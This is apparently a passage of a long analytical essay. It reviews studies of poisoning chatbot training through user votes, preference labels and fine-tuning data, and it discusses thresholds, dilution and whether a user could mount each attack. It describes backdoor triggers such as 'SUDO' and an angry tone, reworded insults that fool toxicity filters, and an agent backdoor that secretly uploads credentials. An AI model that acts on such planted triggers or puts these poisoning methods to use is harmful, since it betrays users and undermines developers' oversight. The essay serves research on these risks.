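Research on attacking chatbots from the user's side predates the thumbs-up research. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that developers retrain from time to time on recent conversations. The model learns to imitate the users' messages, and the developer leaves out the chatbot's own replies to avoid reinforcing its mistakes. An attacker can therefore write the text that the model will learn to copy, which a rating button doesn't allow.

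The researchers attacked two small models, a 140-million-parameter version of BART trained on everyday dialogues and BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter Facebook chatbot trained on dialogues selected for empathy and other good qualities. Other chatbots played the honest users. Each training run used 60,000 pairs of context and reply, and the attackers put insults into from 1% to 40% of the conversations.

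Making the chatbots rude to everyone was hard. When 1% of conversations were poisoned, at most 0.2% of replies to harmless messages were toxic. When 30% were poisoned, the share rose to 22% for BART and 7.6% for BlenderBot. Toxic messages drew toxic replies much more often, in up to 14% of cases when 1% of conversations were poisoned.

In a second attack, the malicious user wrote a harmless message containing a trigger word and then answered the chatbot's reply with an insult. The table shows what share of the chatbot's replies to messages containing the trigger were toxic.

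| Poisoned conversations | BART, varied insults | BlenderBot, varied insults | BlenderBot, repetitive insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 74.8% | 6.5% | 70.6% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 2.2% | 99.5% |

Weeks and colleagues credit BlenderBot's resistance to its carefully chosen training data. The last column complicates that explanation, because the attack succeeded almost completely on the same model once the insults resembled one another. A model learns a narrow lesson repeated many times more easily than a broad one, but a developer can also catch the narrow lesson more easily by searching for near-duplicates. The same is true of the coin-flip attack, which repeatedly rewards a handful of sentences.

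Filters worked well against attackers who didn't expect them. A toxicity classifier that removed insults before training cut BART's toxic replies to the trigger from 89.6% to 0.02%. When the attackers reworded their insults to fool such classifiers, BART's rate rose back to 47%, although BlenderBot's stayed below 3%. False facts would be harder to filter, because an invented interest rate decision reads like a real one and lacks the shared features that let a classifier learn to recognize insults.

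### Poisoned prompts without votes

In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can only submit prompts and cannot rate responses. The developer later uses these prompts in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot writes responses and a fixed classifier rewards those that look harmless. The attacker aims to make the chatbot toxic whenever a certain politician's name comes up.

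Since the classifier penalizes toxic text, the attacker has to find prompts whose responses are toxic but still score well. Chen and colleagues looked for them in two ways. In the first, they ran existing sentences through GPT-2, a small public model, and kept those with the right combination of scores. In the second, they put a suitable toxic sentence into the prompt and computed a prefix that made the model repeat it. This second method, like the coin flip, relies on the model's tendency to copy.

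Their main result is for Meta's Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Of 4,000 prompts, 40 (1%) were poisoned. The researchers had the model respond to toxic comments from Wikipedia and measured the toxicity of its responses on a scale from 0 to 1. With the second method, the average was 0.254 when the prompt included the politician's name and 0.078 when it didn't. The original model had scored below 0.08 in both cases.

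The rest of the data gives reason to doubt that 40 prompts did so much damage. With more poison, the score for prompts with the name fell from 0.254 to 0.179 at 5% and 0.184 at 10%, and even at 50% it was only 0.217. An attack that depends on the number of poisoned prompts shouldn't get weaker when that number grows fiftyfold. In one test on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, randomly chosen sentences containing the name produced a score of 0.256, more than the 0.199 from the optimized prompts. Reinforcement learning is noisy, and the tables give a single score for each setting without a margin of error, so some of the 0.254 may be luck.

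Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 attackers would be enough, based on training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts and an average of about 38 prompts per user in OpenAI's 2022 data. They assume that the attackers' prompts make it into training, but concede that ChatGPT might refuse many of them. Unlike the vote-based attack, theirs doesn't require the attacker to rate anything. Their experiment does show that prompts alone can influence training if developers reuse customers' prompts and the reward model makes mistakes that the attacker can predict.

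More recently, in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) used only prompts to attack a different kind of service, one that updates a model on a user's messages during a single session. The changes disappear when the session ends and never reach other users.

### Steps that the experiments skip

Hilel's team put every poisoned example straight into the training set, and the researchers acknowledge that companies' undisclosed filters may already stop the attack.

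The experiments also train the chatbot directly on each vote, using KTO or DPO. No large company has described doing this with thumbs data. If the votes instead train a separate reward model, that model may learn to give the false sentence a high score, but the chatbot must write the sentence during training to be rewarded for it. A chatbot that would write it once in 100,000 answers will probably never receive that reward.

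Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar difference with a stronger attacker, who reverses the preferences in a dataset whenever a trigger phrase appears. On a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, reversing 2% of the comparisons was enough to create a fully reliable backdoor when training used DPO. Reversing 5% had no meaningful effect when training used a separate reward model. The attack on reward-model training succeeded when the researchers had also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning stage, presumably because the model then already produced the bad behavior often enough for the reward to strengthen it. A developer who uses upvoted responses both as examples to imitate and as training data for a reward model would let users poison both stages.

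In the same study, Sanderson and colleagues found that a round of clean preference training pushed the success rate of an earlier backdoor close to zero, although the backdoor remained dormant in the model. *LLM Hypnosis* calls its changes persistent, but its basic experiments test the model right after a single round of training. A chatbot updated every few weeks might lose a planted fact as easily as it learned it.

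Finally, no other reward influenced Zephyr's training. At Meta, the predictor of heart reactions competed with rewards for helpfulness and safety. A helpfulness reward might well count against a false claim about the Federal Reserve, though it may not count against one about wags. The predictor can also fail to learn what a vote was for. Nie and colleagues found that models trained on user signals gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the last response. The models could also predict votes from the type of conversation, because users give thumbs-ups more freely in some types than in others. Such a model might learn from 200 dishonest votes only how people tend to rate conversations with coin flips.

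## What the published poisoning percentages measure

Papers on poisoned feedback usually report a poison share, which is the percentage of training examples that come from the attacker. The best-known figure, 0.5%, comes from Rando and Tramèr's experiments with a malicious annotator. That share was enough to corrupt a reward model, but the chatbot trained with that reward model still behaved normally. Changing the chatbot's behavior took a share of 5%.

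### What 212 wrong choices did to a reward model

Rando and Tramèr wanted to create a password that would make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness, added the trigger word "SUDO" to randomly chosen prompts and swapped the labels for those prompts. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, they altered 212 comparisons.

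They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested them on about 2,200 new comparisons. Averaged over the two sizes, models trained without poison gave the harmless response the higher score in 75% of comparisons, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. With 212 swapped comparisons, this accuracy fell to 44% on prompts with the trigger and hardly changed on the others. Six other triggers, one of them a single dollar sign, worked about as well.

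The well-known 44% accuracy is closer to guessing than to reversal. A reward model that scored at random would reach 50%, while one that had completely reversed its judgments would reach about 25%, because it would be wrong wherever the clean model was right. Accuracy fell to around 30%, close to full reversal, only when the poison share reached 4% to 5%. Adding more poison then made little difference.

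The effect may be weak partly because many swapped comparisons contain little information about harm. In an example from Sanderson and colleagues, who used the same dataset, a user asks for advice on ambushing a politician. One response is "Ummm I have no idea", and the other remarks that this is a very serious question. Neither helps the user, so swapping the labels provides almost no useful signal. Choosing clearer cases didn't reliably strengthen the effect. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness, the effect on the smaller reward model was weaker than with random choices at 0.5% poisoning and stronger at 3%.

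### Why the chatbot needed ten times as much

Rando and Tramèr then trained chatbots of both sizes with a poisoned reward model, using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. During this training, the chatbots responded to the same prompts used to train the reward model, including those with the trigger. Rando and Tramèr tested the finished chatbots on 224 prompts and used a clean reward model to evaluate the answers.

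At shares of up to 4%, the trigger didn't unlock harmful answers. At 5%, or about 2,100 swapped comparisons, it did, and at 10% the effect was stronger. Between 4% and 5%, the accuracy of the smaller reward model had only fallen from 30% to 28%. The reward model was already thoroughly corrupted, then, when the chatbot still resisted. (The exact threshold deserves less trust, since reinforcement learning runs vary by chance.)

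Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the chatbot writes. Suppose the chatbot writes one answer per prompt, and 1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger are harmful. Then 212 such prompts would produce about two harmful answers to reward, and 2,100 would produce 21.

Prompts without the trigger also push the other way. Let α be the share of prompts with the trigger and p the probability of a harmful answer, which at the start is about the same with and without it. With the trigger, the harmful answer scores Δ points more than the harmless one, and without it Δ′ points less. The average push toward harmful answers in general is then proportional to

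$$p(1-p)\,\big[\alpha\,\Delta - (1-\alpha)\,\Delta'\big]$$

If the two gaps are equal and α is 5%, the bracket is −0.9Δ, so training first makes the chatbot more harmless everywhere, including on prompts with the trigger. As harmful answers become rarer, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks, so the chatbot has to learn to treat the trigger as an exception before it stops producing harmful answers altogether. The formula exaggerates this difficulty, because a real network can start learning the exception from the first update. But it shows why an attack with a small α can fail even when the reward model is badly corrupted.

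The drift penalty adds to this. As with any reward, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a harmful answer by

$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

A reward model that only slightly prefers harm has a small Δ, so the chatbot stays close to its starting behavior. Rando and Tramèr found that their reward models preferred harmful answers more confidently as the share of poison, α, rose. But α doesn't appear in this expression, so given unlimited training and an equally confident reward model, a chatbot that could recognize the trigger would end up just as harmful at 0.5% as at 5%. The 5% threshold depends on how long training lasts, how large β is and how the chatbot behaves at the start, and can differ in other companies' training.

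Rando and Tramèr's other explanation is that annotators disagree so often that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels, deliberate or not. They didn't test this separately from the other explanations. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack succeeded if they trained for two passes over the data instead of one, or if they poisoned only conversations about murder. In the second case, the trigger had little effect on other topics.

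Rando and Tramèr conclude from the two-pass run that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. The chatbot processed a prompt with the trigger about 2,550 times, more often than in a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeated the same prompts and also doubled the exposure to prompts without the trigger.

It is also hard to say how well these results apply to a modern chatbot. When asked whether to run over a person blocking the car, the unpoisoned chatbots replied "Sorry, what?" The chatbots poisoned at a 10% share replied with only three dots to several harmful prompts that didn't contain the trigger. The clean reward model rated such answers harmless, but any human tester would have noticed them.

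The poisoned examples had also been part of the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr say that the attack works even when they are left out of that stage. Experiments by Sanderson and colleagues make that doubtful, since poisoning only the reward model failed in their tests. However, their paper is unclear about which model produced this result. The relevant chart is labeled with the name of the smallest Qwen model, which, according to the text, also resisted the combined attack.

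### How far the reward model has to lean

Baumgärtner and colleagues looked for the point at which a chatbot starts to follow a poisoned reward model. They used comparisons designed to promote praise or criticism of a named target. They added 3,500 of these to a collection of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons (4.6%).

The chatbot, an 11-billion-parameter model, then generated 32 responses to each prompt and was trained to imitate the highest-scoring one. This is close to the rejection sampling that Meta uses. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning the wanted mentions were increasing and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Praise worked best, appearing in at least 95% of answers for all six targets on the Anthropic data and four of six on the Reddit data. It often had nothing to do with the question. Criticism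 was harder to plant and in several cases hardly appeared.

The attack succeeded only if the reward model scored the attacker's response higher than the one people had liked in at least 82.8% of comparisons, except for criticism of Coca-Cola, which succeeded narrowly at 71.4%. Baumgärtner and colleagues read this threshold off their 24 cases afterwards and didn't test it by varying the reward model, so it is less precise than the decimal suggests. Rando and Tramèr's reward models scored the harmful response higher in 56% of comparisons at a poisoning share of 0.5% and in about 72% at 5%. The tests are too different to compare directly, but in both studies the attack needed the reward model to score the attacker's response higher in more than a slight majority of comparisons.

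Part of the preference for the attacker's responses existed before the attack. On the Reddit data, even the clean reward model preferred them 65% of the time, presumably because Google's PaLM 2 wrote them and Reddit users wrote the competing answers. An attacker who can't write responses doesn't have this advantage.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also found that every attack succeeded in which the fine-tuned chatbot already produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model probably needs a target that the clean chatbot mentions at least that often by itself. The arithmetic of choosing the best response makes this plausible. If the chatbot produces the mention with probability p, the chance that at least one of 32 responses contains it is

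$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

At p = 5.3%, this is 82%, so the reward model can usually choose a response the attacker would like. At p = 0.1%, it is 3%.

A user-level attacker therefore faces the elicitation problem twice, first while collecting votes and again during training. A special prompt can raise p while the attacker collects votes, but the developer selects the prompts used in training.

### Attacks on direct preference training

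DPO avoids this bottleneck because it trains on responses already in the dataset rather than new ones written by the chatbot, so attacks on it should need less poison. Sanderson and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* by Pathmanathan and colleagues, with establishing that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO. In their own experiments with the smallest Qwen model, reversing 1.5% of the comparisons made the model give harmful answers to 92.8% of prompts with the trigger.

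Most of these attacks use a fixed trigger, but *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses anger. Its backdoor is meant to activate whenever a user makes a violent request in an angry tone, whatever the exact words. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate several thousand angry sentences, grouped them by similarity and took the most typical sentence from each group. They added these to violent requests and swapped the labels. After training on data with 1% of comparisons poisoned, or about 400, three models gave harmful answers to between 42% and 72% of violent requests with angry sentences that hadn't appeared in training.

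These models weren't very safe to begin with, since they also gave harmful answers to 14% to 24% of normal prompts. Still, the difference is large, and it mostly persisted when Dutta and colleagues used PPO with a separate reward model. A poisoned share of 1% then led to 57% harmful answers from one model and 66% from another, whereas Rando and Tramèr had needed 5%. Better triggers can't fully explain the lower share, because the word "SUDO" also worked at 1% in the new experiments, with success rates of about 62%. The newer attack is narrower, targeting only violent requests, and Dutta and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of comparing average scores. They also put poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which may explain why their results differ so much from those of Sanderson and colleagues.

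### How the effect grows with the share

A single percentage can't show how quickly an attack weakens when honest data is added. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and left the fine-tuning data clean. Their attacker takes a response that people preferred, has GPT-4o-mini add a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and adds "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger.

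The logarithm of how often the model mentioned the target rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Tesla, the fitted line is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where f is the frequency of mentions and r the poison share. Without poison, the line gives 0.06%, or about one answer in 1,650. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by 4.2:

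| Poison share | Poisoned comparisons | Answers that mention Tesla, from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | about 800 | 0.12% |
| 1% | about 1,600 | 0.25% |
| 3% | about 4,800 | 4.5% |
| 5% | about 8,000 | 79% |

The line that Fu and colleagues fit to their results suggests that a very small amount of poison barely changes a model, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can change it substantially. At 0.5% poison the mentions double, but from so low a level that hardly anyone would notice. At 0.01% they increase by only about 1.4% of their original frequency. Because the growth is exponential, the effect is large only near the top of the range, and a large service would be near the bottom.

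The line is only a rough description. At a share of 3%, it predicts that Llama 3 would mention Trump in 189% of answers, which is impossible, so the true curve must flatten. At the same share, it predicts that Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion parameters would mention Tesla in 6% of answers, but the main experiment found 65%. The curve may well be S-shaped, with a steep part whose position depends on the model and the target.

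The main experiment also shows that the poisoned share alone poorly predicts the effect. With 3% poison throughout, the average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for one model to 82 for another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The wording of the trigger mattered just as much. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3, changing the trigger from "What do you think?" to "SUDO" raised the effect from 6 points to 97, perhaps because models learn an odd word as a signal more easily than a common question.

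Fu and colleagues also tried the attack at the fine-tuning stage, where the model learns to imitate the responses. The average effect rose from 4 to 86 points for Microsoft's small Phi-2 model and from 43 to 95 for Llama 3. A developer who trains a model to imitate upvoted responses may therefore be much more exposed than one who trains on comparisons. For the same reason, results from experiments that poison both stages, such as those in *Best-of-Venom*, can't be attributed to preference training alone.

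### Learning the preference without changing the answers

The most recent of these experiments, a DPO test in an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), used much more poisoned data but had a much weaker effect. The paper mainly studies supervised fine-tuning, where poisoning 2% to 10% of the data gave success rates of 82% to 100%. In the DPO test, a tenth of the comparisons were about AI, and in these the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI while the rejected one gave similar information without that view.

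After training, Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, criticized AI without being asked in 30% of its answers to new prompts about AI, up from 1%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did so in 7%, also up from 1%. Yet both had learned the poisoned comparisons almost perfectly. Pythia gave the attacker's response the higher probability in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%.

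Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one with −95. If training moves them to −105 and −130, the preferred response is now much more likely than the rejected one. But it is also about 150 times less likely than it was before training, and the lost probability has gone to responses outside the dataset. *LLM Hypnosis* found the same gap between choosing a false sentence and writing it.

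Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the difference between 7% and 30% may partly be chance. Sanderson and colleagues reached 92.8% with 1.5% poison, and that gap is too large to be chance. The attackers' different goals may explain it. A language model has usually learned to answer harmful requests before safety training teaches it to refuse, so a backdoor only has to restore an old behavior, while an attack that makes the model complain about AI unprompted has to teach a new one. If this is right, the highest percentages come from attacks that restore old behavior, and they are a poor guide to how well an attack can plant a false fact or an opinion.

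### What the percentages are a share of

A percentage also depends on which dataset the researchers divide by. The 212 comparisons were 0.5% of the harmlessness data, but they would be 0.13% of Anthropic's full dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs as Fu and colleagues used it. A developer who trains one reward model on all kinds of judgments would report the smaller percentage for the same attack.

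The 1% reported in *Best-of-Venom* understates the attacker's share of the data at fine-tuning, the stage where models are most easily poisoned. The 1% is a share of the comparisons from Reddit, many of which use the same prompt. For fine-tuning, Baumgärtner and colleagues kept only the most upvoted reply to each prompt, which left about 39,000 examples. The attacker's 2,000 responses made up 5.1% of these.

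Sanderson and colleagues add together percentages of two different datasets. In their fine-tuning stage, the percentage is a share of the 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, not of all 24,500. Poisoning 2% of the refusals takes 90 examples, less than 0.4% of the full set, and was enough for a success rate above 90% before preference training.

They then compare ways of using a "total budget" of 1.5%. Putting all of it into the comparisons for DPO gave the 92.8%, while splitting it into 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons gave 100%. The first attack takes about 640 examples and the second about 450, so the split attack is better by more than the percentages suggest.

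The published percentages all exclude training that uses no human preferences. Developers can train a chatbot on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that a program has checked. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this kind of reinforcement learning has no preference labels to poison. A share of the preference data may therefore be a much smaller share of everything that shapes the finished chatbot.

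### Which of these attacks a user could have carried out

The table lists the main results with the number of examples behind each percentage. Some counts for the experiments on Anthropic's harmlessness data are estimates based on its 42,500 comparisons.

| Study and attacker | Poison share | Count | Stage measured | Result | Could a user have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr: annotator who makes wrong choices | 0.5% | 212 | Reward model | Accuracy with trigger falls from 75% to 44% | Only if the chatbot wrote harmful answers and offered pairs to choose from |
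| Same attacker | 5% | about 2,100 | Chatbot after PPO | Trigger unlocks harmful answers | Same conditions, and the developer must reuse the prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues: party who inserts pairs | 1% | 3,500 | Chatbot after best-of-32 | Praise in at least 95% of answers for 4 of 6 targets | No, the attacker writes the responses |
| Same attacker, smaller dataset | 4.6% | 2,000 | Chatbot after best-of-32 | The same for 6 of 6 targets | No, for the same reason |
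| Fu and colleagues: party who rewrites responses | 3% | about 4,800 | Chatbot after DPO | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 82 points | No, the attacker edits the preferred response |
| Dutta and colleagues: annotator who adds triggers and swaps labels | 1% | about 400 | Chatbot after DPO | 42% to 72% harmful answers | No, it needs existing harmful answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues: label flipper | 1.5% | about 640 | Chatbot after DPO | 92.8% harmful answers with trigger | No, users can't change recorded choices |
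| Same attacker | 5% | about 2,100 | Chatbot after PPO | Almost no effect | No, for the same reason |
| Wu and colleagues: party who supplies a dataset | 10% | not stated | Chatbot after DPO | 7% and 30% of answers criticize AI | No, the attacker writes both responses |

A user could imitate some of the attacks marked "No" by asking the chatbot to praise Coca-Cola or criticize AI. But each answer would follow a prompt that asked for it, and *LLM Hypnosis* suggests that such examples affect a model less than freely written ones.

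The annotator in Rando and Tramèr's attack comes closest to a chatbot user. But the attack also needs the developer to reuse the annotator's prompts in reinforcement learning, which Rando and Tramèr call a crucial assumption. If a company trained a reward model on users' ratings but ran reinforcement learning on its own prompts, the chatbot would never be trained on the trigger and so couldn't learn to respond to it.

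## Whether honest ratings dilute an attack

Two hundred dishonest ratings among a million make up 0.02% of the total. That is a twenty-fifth of the 0.5% with which Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model, so it is tempting to conclude that a large service has nothing to fear from a few hundred bad votes. *Dilution* is the weakening of an attack by honest data in the same training set. The argument that it protects large services has three premises:

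1. Honest ratings vastly outnumber the attacker's.
2. The honest ratings concern the same behavior that the attacker wants to change.
3. Training averages over all of these ratings.

If all of this is true, the effect of a fixed number of dishonest votes shrinks toward zero as the service grows. A popular chatbot probably does receive many honest ratings, even though most users never vote. The assumption that those ratings concern the same behavior as the dishonest ones is more doubtful.

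### Counting only the votes on one behavior

A small model shows how much depends on this. Imagine a reward model that keeps a separate tally for each kind of behavior. An attacker casts a upvotes for one behavior, and honest users cast n votes on it, a fraction h of them upvotes. The approval rate and its log-odds (the natural logarithm of upvotes divided by downvotes) are

$$\text{approval} = \frac{a + hn}{a + n}, \qquad \text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{a + hn}{(1-h)\,n}$$

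A classifier that predicts thumbs-ups computes log-odds internally, so the log-odds can serve as the behavior's score. The table assumes 200 attacker votes and a behavior that honest users favor half the time. The last two columns show how much the best policy under the drift penalty would multiply the behavior's odds relative to an alternative with 50% approval.

| Honest votes on the behavior | Approval | Log-odds | Odds multiplied by, β = 1 | Odds multiplied by, β = 0.1 |
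|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50.1% | 0.004 | 1.004 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 75% | 1.10 | 3 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 97.6% | 3.71 | 41 | about 10¹⁶ |

The same 200 votes are negligible in the top row and overwhelming in the bottom one. The formula doesn't include the total number of ratings the service collects, so adding a million votes on recipes and cover letters would leave every row unchanged.

The figures in the last column are limits that real training would never reach. They also depend on using log-odds as the reward. If the developer uses the predicted probability instead, the difference in reward between 97.6% and 50% is less than 0.5, and with β at 0.1 the factor in the bottom row drops from 10¹⁶ to about 117.

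Honest users who dislike the behavior protect the model much better than indifferent ones. If 90% of them downvote it, 250 honest votes are enough to bring approval back down to 50%. But if users rate one message in a thousand, collecting those votes takes 250,000 messages on the subject. Users would quickly send that many about the stock market, but never about an invented animal. A backdoor would get no honest votes at all, because only the attacker types its trigger.

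A real reward model generalizes rather than keeping such tallies, so honest votes on other animals also influence how it scores a claim about wags. If users mostly upvote true statements, the model may learn to give invented ones a low score. If each of these neighboring votes counted as 0.2% of a direct vote, 100,000 of them would amount to 200 and put the attacker in the middle row. Nobody outside the company can measure that fraction, so the table is better read as a range of possibilities than as a forecast.

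### Why more data doesn't always mean more averaging

The tally averages votes by construction, but a network learns in small steps, and the arithmetic can then come out differently. Suppose a developer trains once through N examples in batches of b, with learning rate η (the size of each step), and k of the examples are poisoned. Each poisoned example pushes the model in the attacker's direction with strength g. There are N/b updates, and in each one the poisoned examples contribute on average a share k/N of the batch. The total push is

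$$\frac{N}{b}\cdot \eta \cdot \frac{k}{N}\, g \;=\; \frac{\eta\, k\, g}{b}$$

Adding honest examples makes the poisoned examples rarer in each batch, but it also adds batches, so the two effects cancel. As long as the honest examples don't influence the attacked behavior, the attack's effect depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

If honest examples push the model in the opposite direction from poisoned ones, training moves it toward a point where the two balance. That point depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, which is the premise of the dilution argument. The share also matters if the developer trains on a fixed number of examples drawn from a larger pool.

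### Experiments with a fixed number of poisoned examples

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

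Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden some dilution. To separate the two effects, the team trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Changing the amount of text also made little difference.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the stage where user ratings enter training. They taught Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger phrase, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work hardly changed. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a hundred times as much data raises that number by about three. They warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers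 to German. It worked more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The clean data in the Llama experiment consisted of harmless instructions, which grew a hundredfold, and refusals of harmful requests, which matched the poisoned examples in number. No clean example contained the trigger. In terms of the tally, the researchers added votes on other behaviors and kept n at zero. The result shows that volume alone does not protect a model, but the experiment did not test what happens when honest data directly contradicts the attacker.

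A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a hint. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5 models that had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, whereas tens of thousands of unrelated examples had made little difference when mixed in with the poison.

Part of the contrast comes from the order of training, though, because the corrective examples came last. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's training, enough harmless data afterwards also almost eliminated the backdoor. Harmless data on other subjects therefore weakens a backdoor, but poisoned examples mixed in throughout training keep restoring it. A chatbot attacker who votes for one month and stops would be in a weaker position than one who keeps voting.

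The experiments also show the limits of the formula for the total push. When the researchers cut GPT-3.5's learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The formula correctly predicts an increase, but it predicts a factor of 16 rather than four and a half.

### A threshold that a high share couldn't replace

If the number of poisoned examples matters, making them a large share of the training data should not compensate for having too few. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall*, with an attacker who publishes a ready-made AI agent. The agent runs commands on the user's computer. When the system date is in 2026, it also uploads the user's credentials without telling them.

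The team trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, each time on 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even though 750 made up 49% of the smallest mixture. With about 1,000 or more, it usually was. When they grouped the runs by poisoned share instead, they found no steady trend.

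Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who can train and test the model can pick the best run, while a chatbot user gets whatever the developer's single run produces.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that more clean data doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their experiment is much better evidence for the threshold than for that conclusion, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. A service with a million honest ratings is far outside that range. The threshold also depends on the attack, so an attacker with a new goal can't look it up in advance. It was 750 poisoned examples in this experiment, fewer than 100 for the German answers, and somewhere between 100 and 250 for gibberish. "Near-constant" describes only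 how the threshold changes with the size of the dataset.

Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, the backdoor fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests in 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit, and the others were easy to catch. The clean conversations therefore helped the attacker by teaching the model to respond normally when the backdoor wasn't supposed to fire.

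### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In some cases clean data seems to activate a backdoor as well as hide it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned examples that have almost no effect until someone adds clean ones. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, which contained no German. This relies on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

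When trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the copy never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these added, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

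The effect also appears without hidden signals. In another experiment, each of the 600 poisoned examples answered a user called Michael with one of 208 outdated names of American birds. A model that learns from such answers tends to write like someone from the 19th century. For Qwen3-8B, adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the share of 19th-century-style answers to Michael from 8% to 72%.

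Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features that could account for the unwanted trait, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). Let u be the weight that the model gives the task and v the weight it gives the trigger. There are n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Training then amounts to minimizing

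$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + q\,n_c\,u^2 + a\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

The first term rewards weights that together explain the trait in the poisoned examples. The second penalizes blaming the task, since clean examples have the same task without the trait. The last two keep the model close to its starting point, and here a is the strength of that penalty for the task, not the attacker's votes. The team assumes that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much more prominent feature than a name and a small change in its weight goes a long way. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

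$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here, v is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a v of 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The matching examples show the same task without the trait, so the model learns to link the trait to the trigger instead of the task.

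The experiments agree on the importance of resemblance. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, German answers disappeared again.

For 200 poisoned examples and the same constants, the formula also sets a ceiling of 12%, however much clean data is added. In the number experiments, the model began to learn the trait at about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. When the poisoned share became very small, more clean data weakened the effect again, starting roughly where an average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The regression model doesn't account for this decline, but a large service would be in this range. With 200 dishonest votes in a million and batches of 64, a poisoned example turns up about once in 78 batches. This evidence, which comes from two small language models and an even smaller image classifier, therefore gives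 no reason to expect honest ratings to strengthen an attack at that scale.

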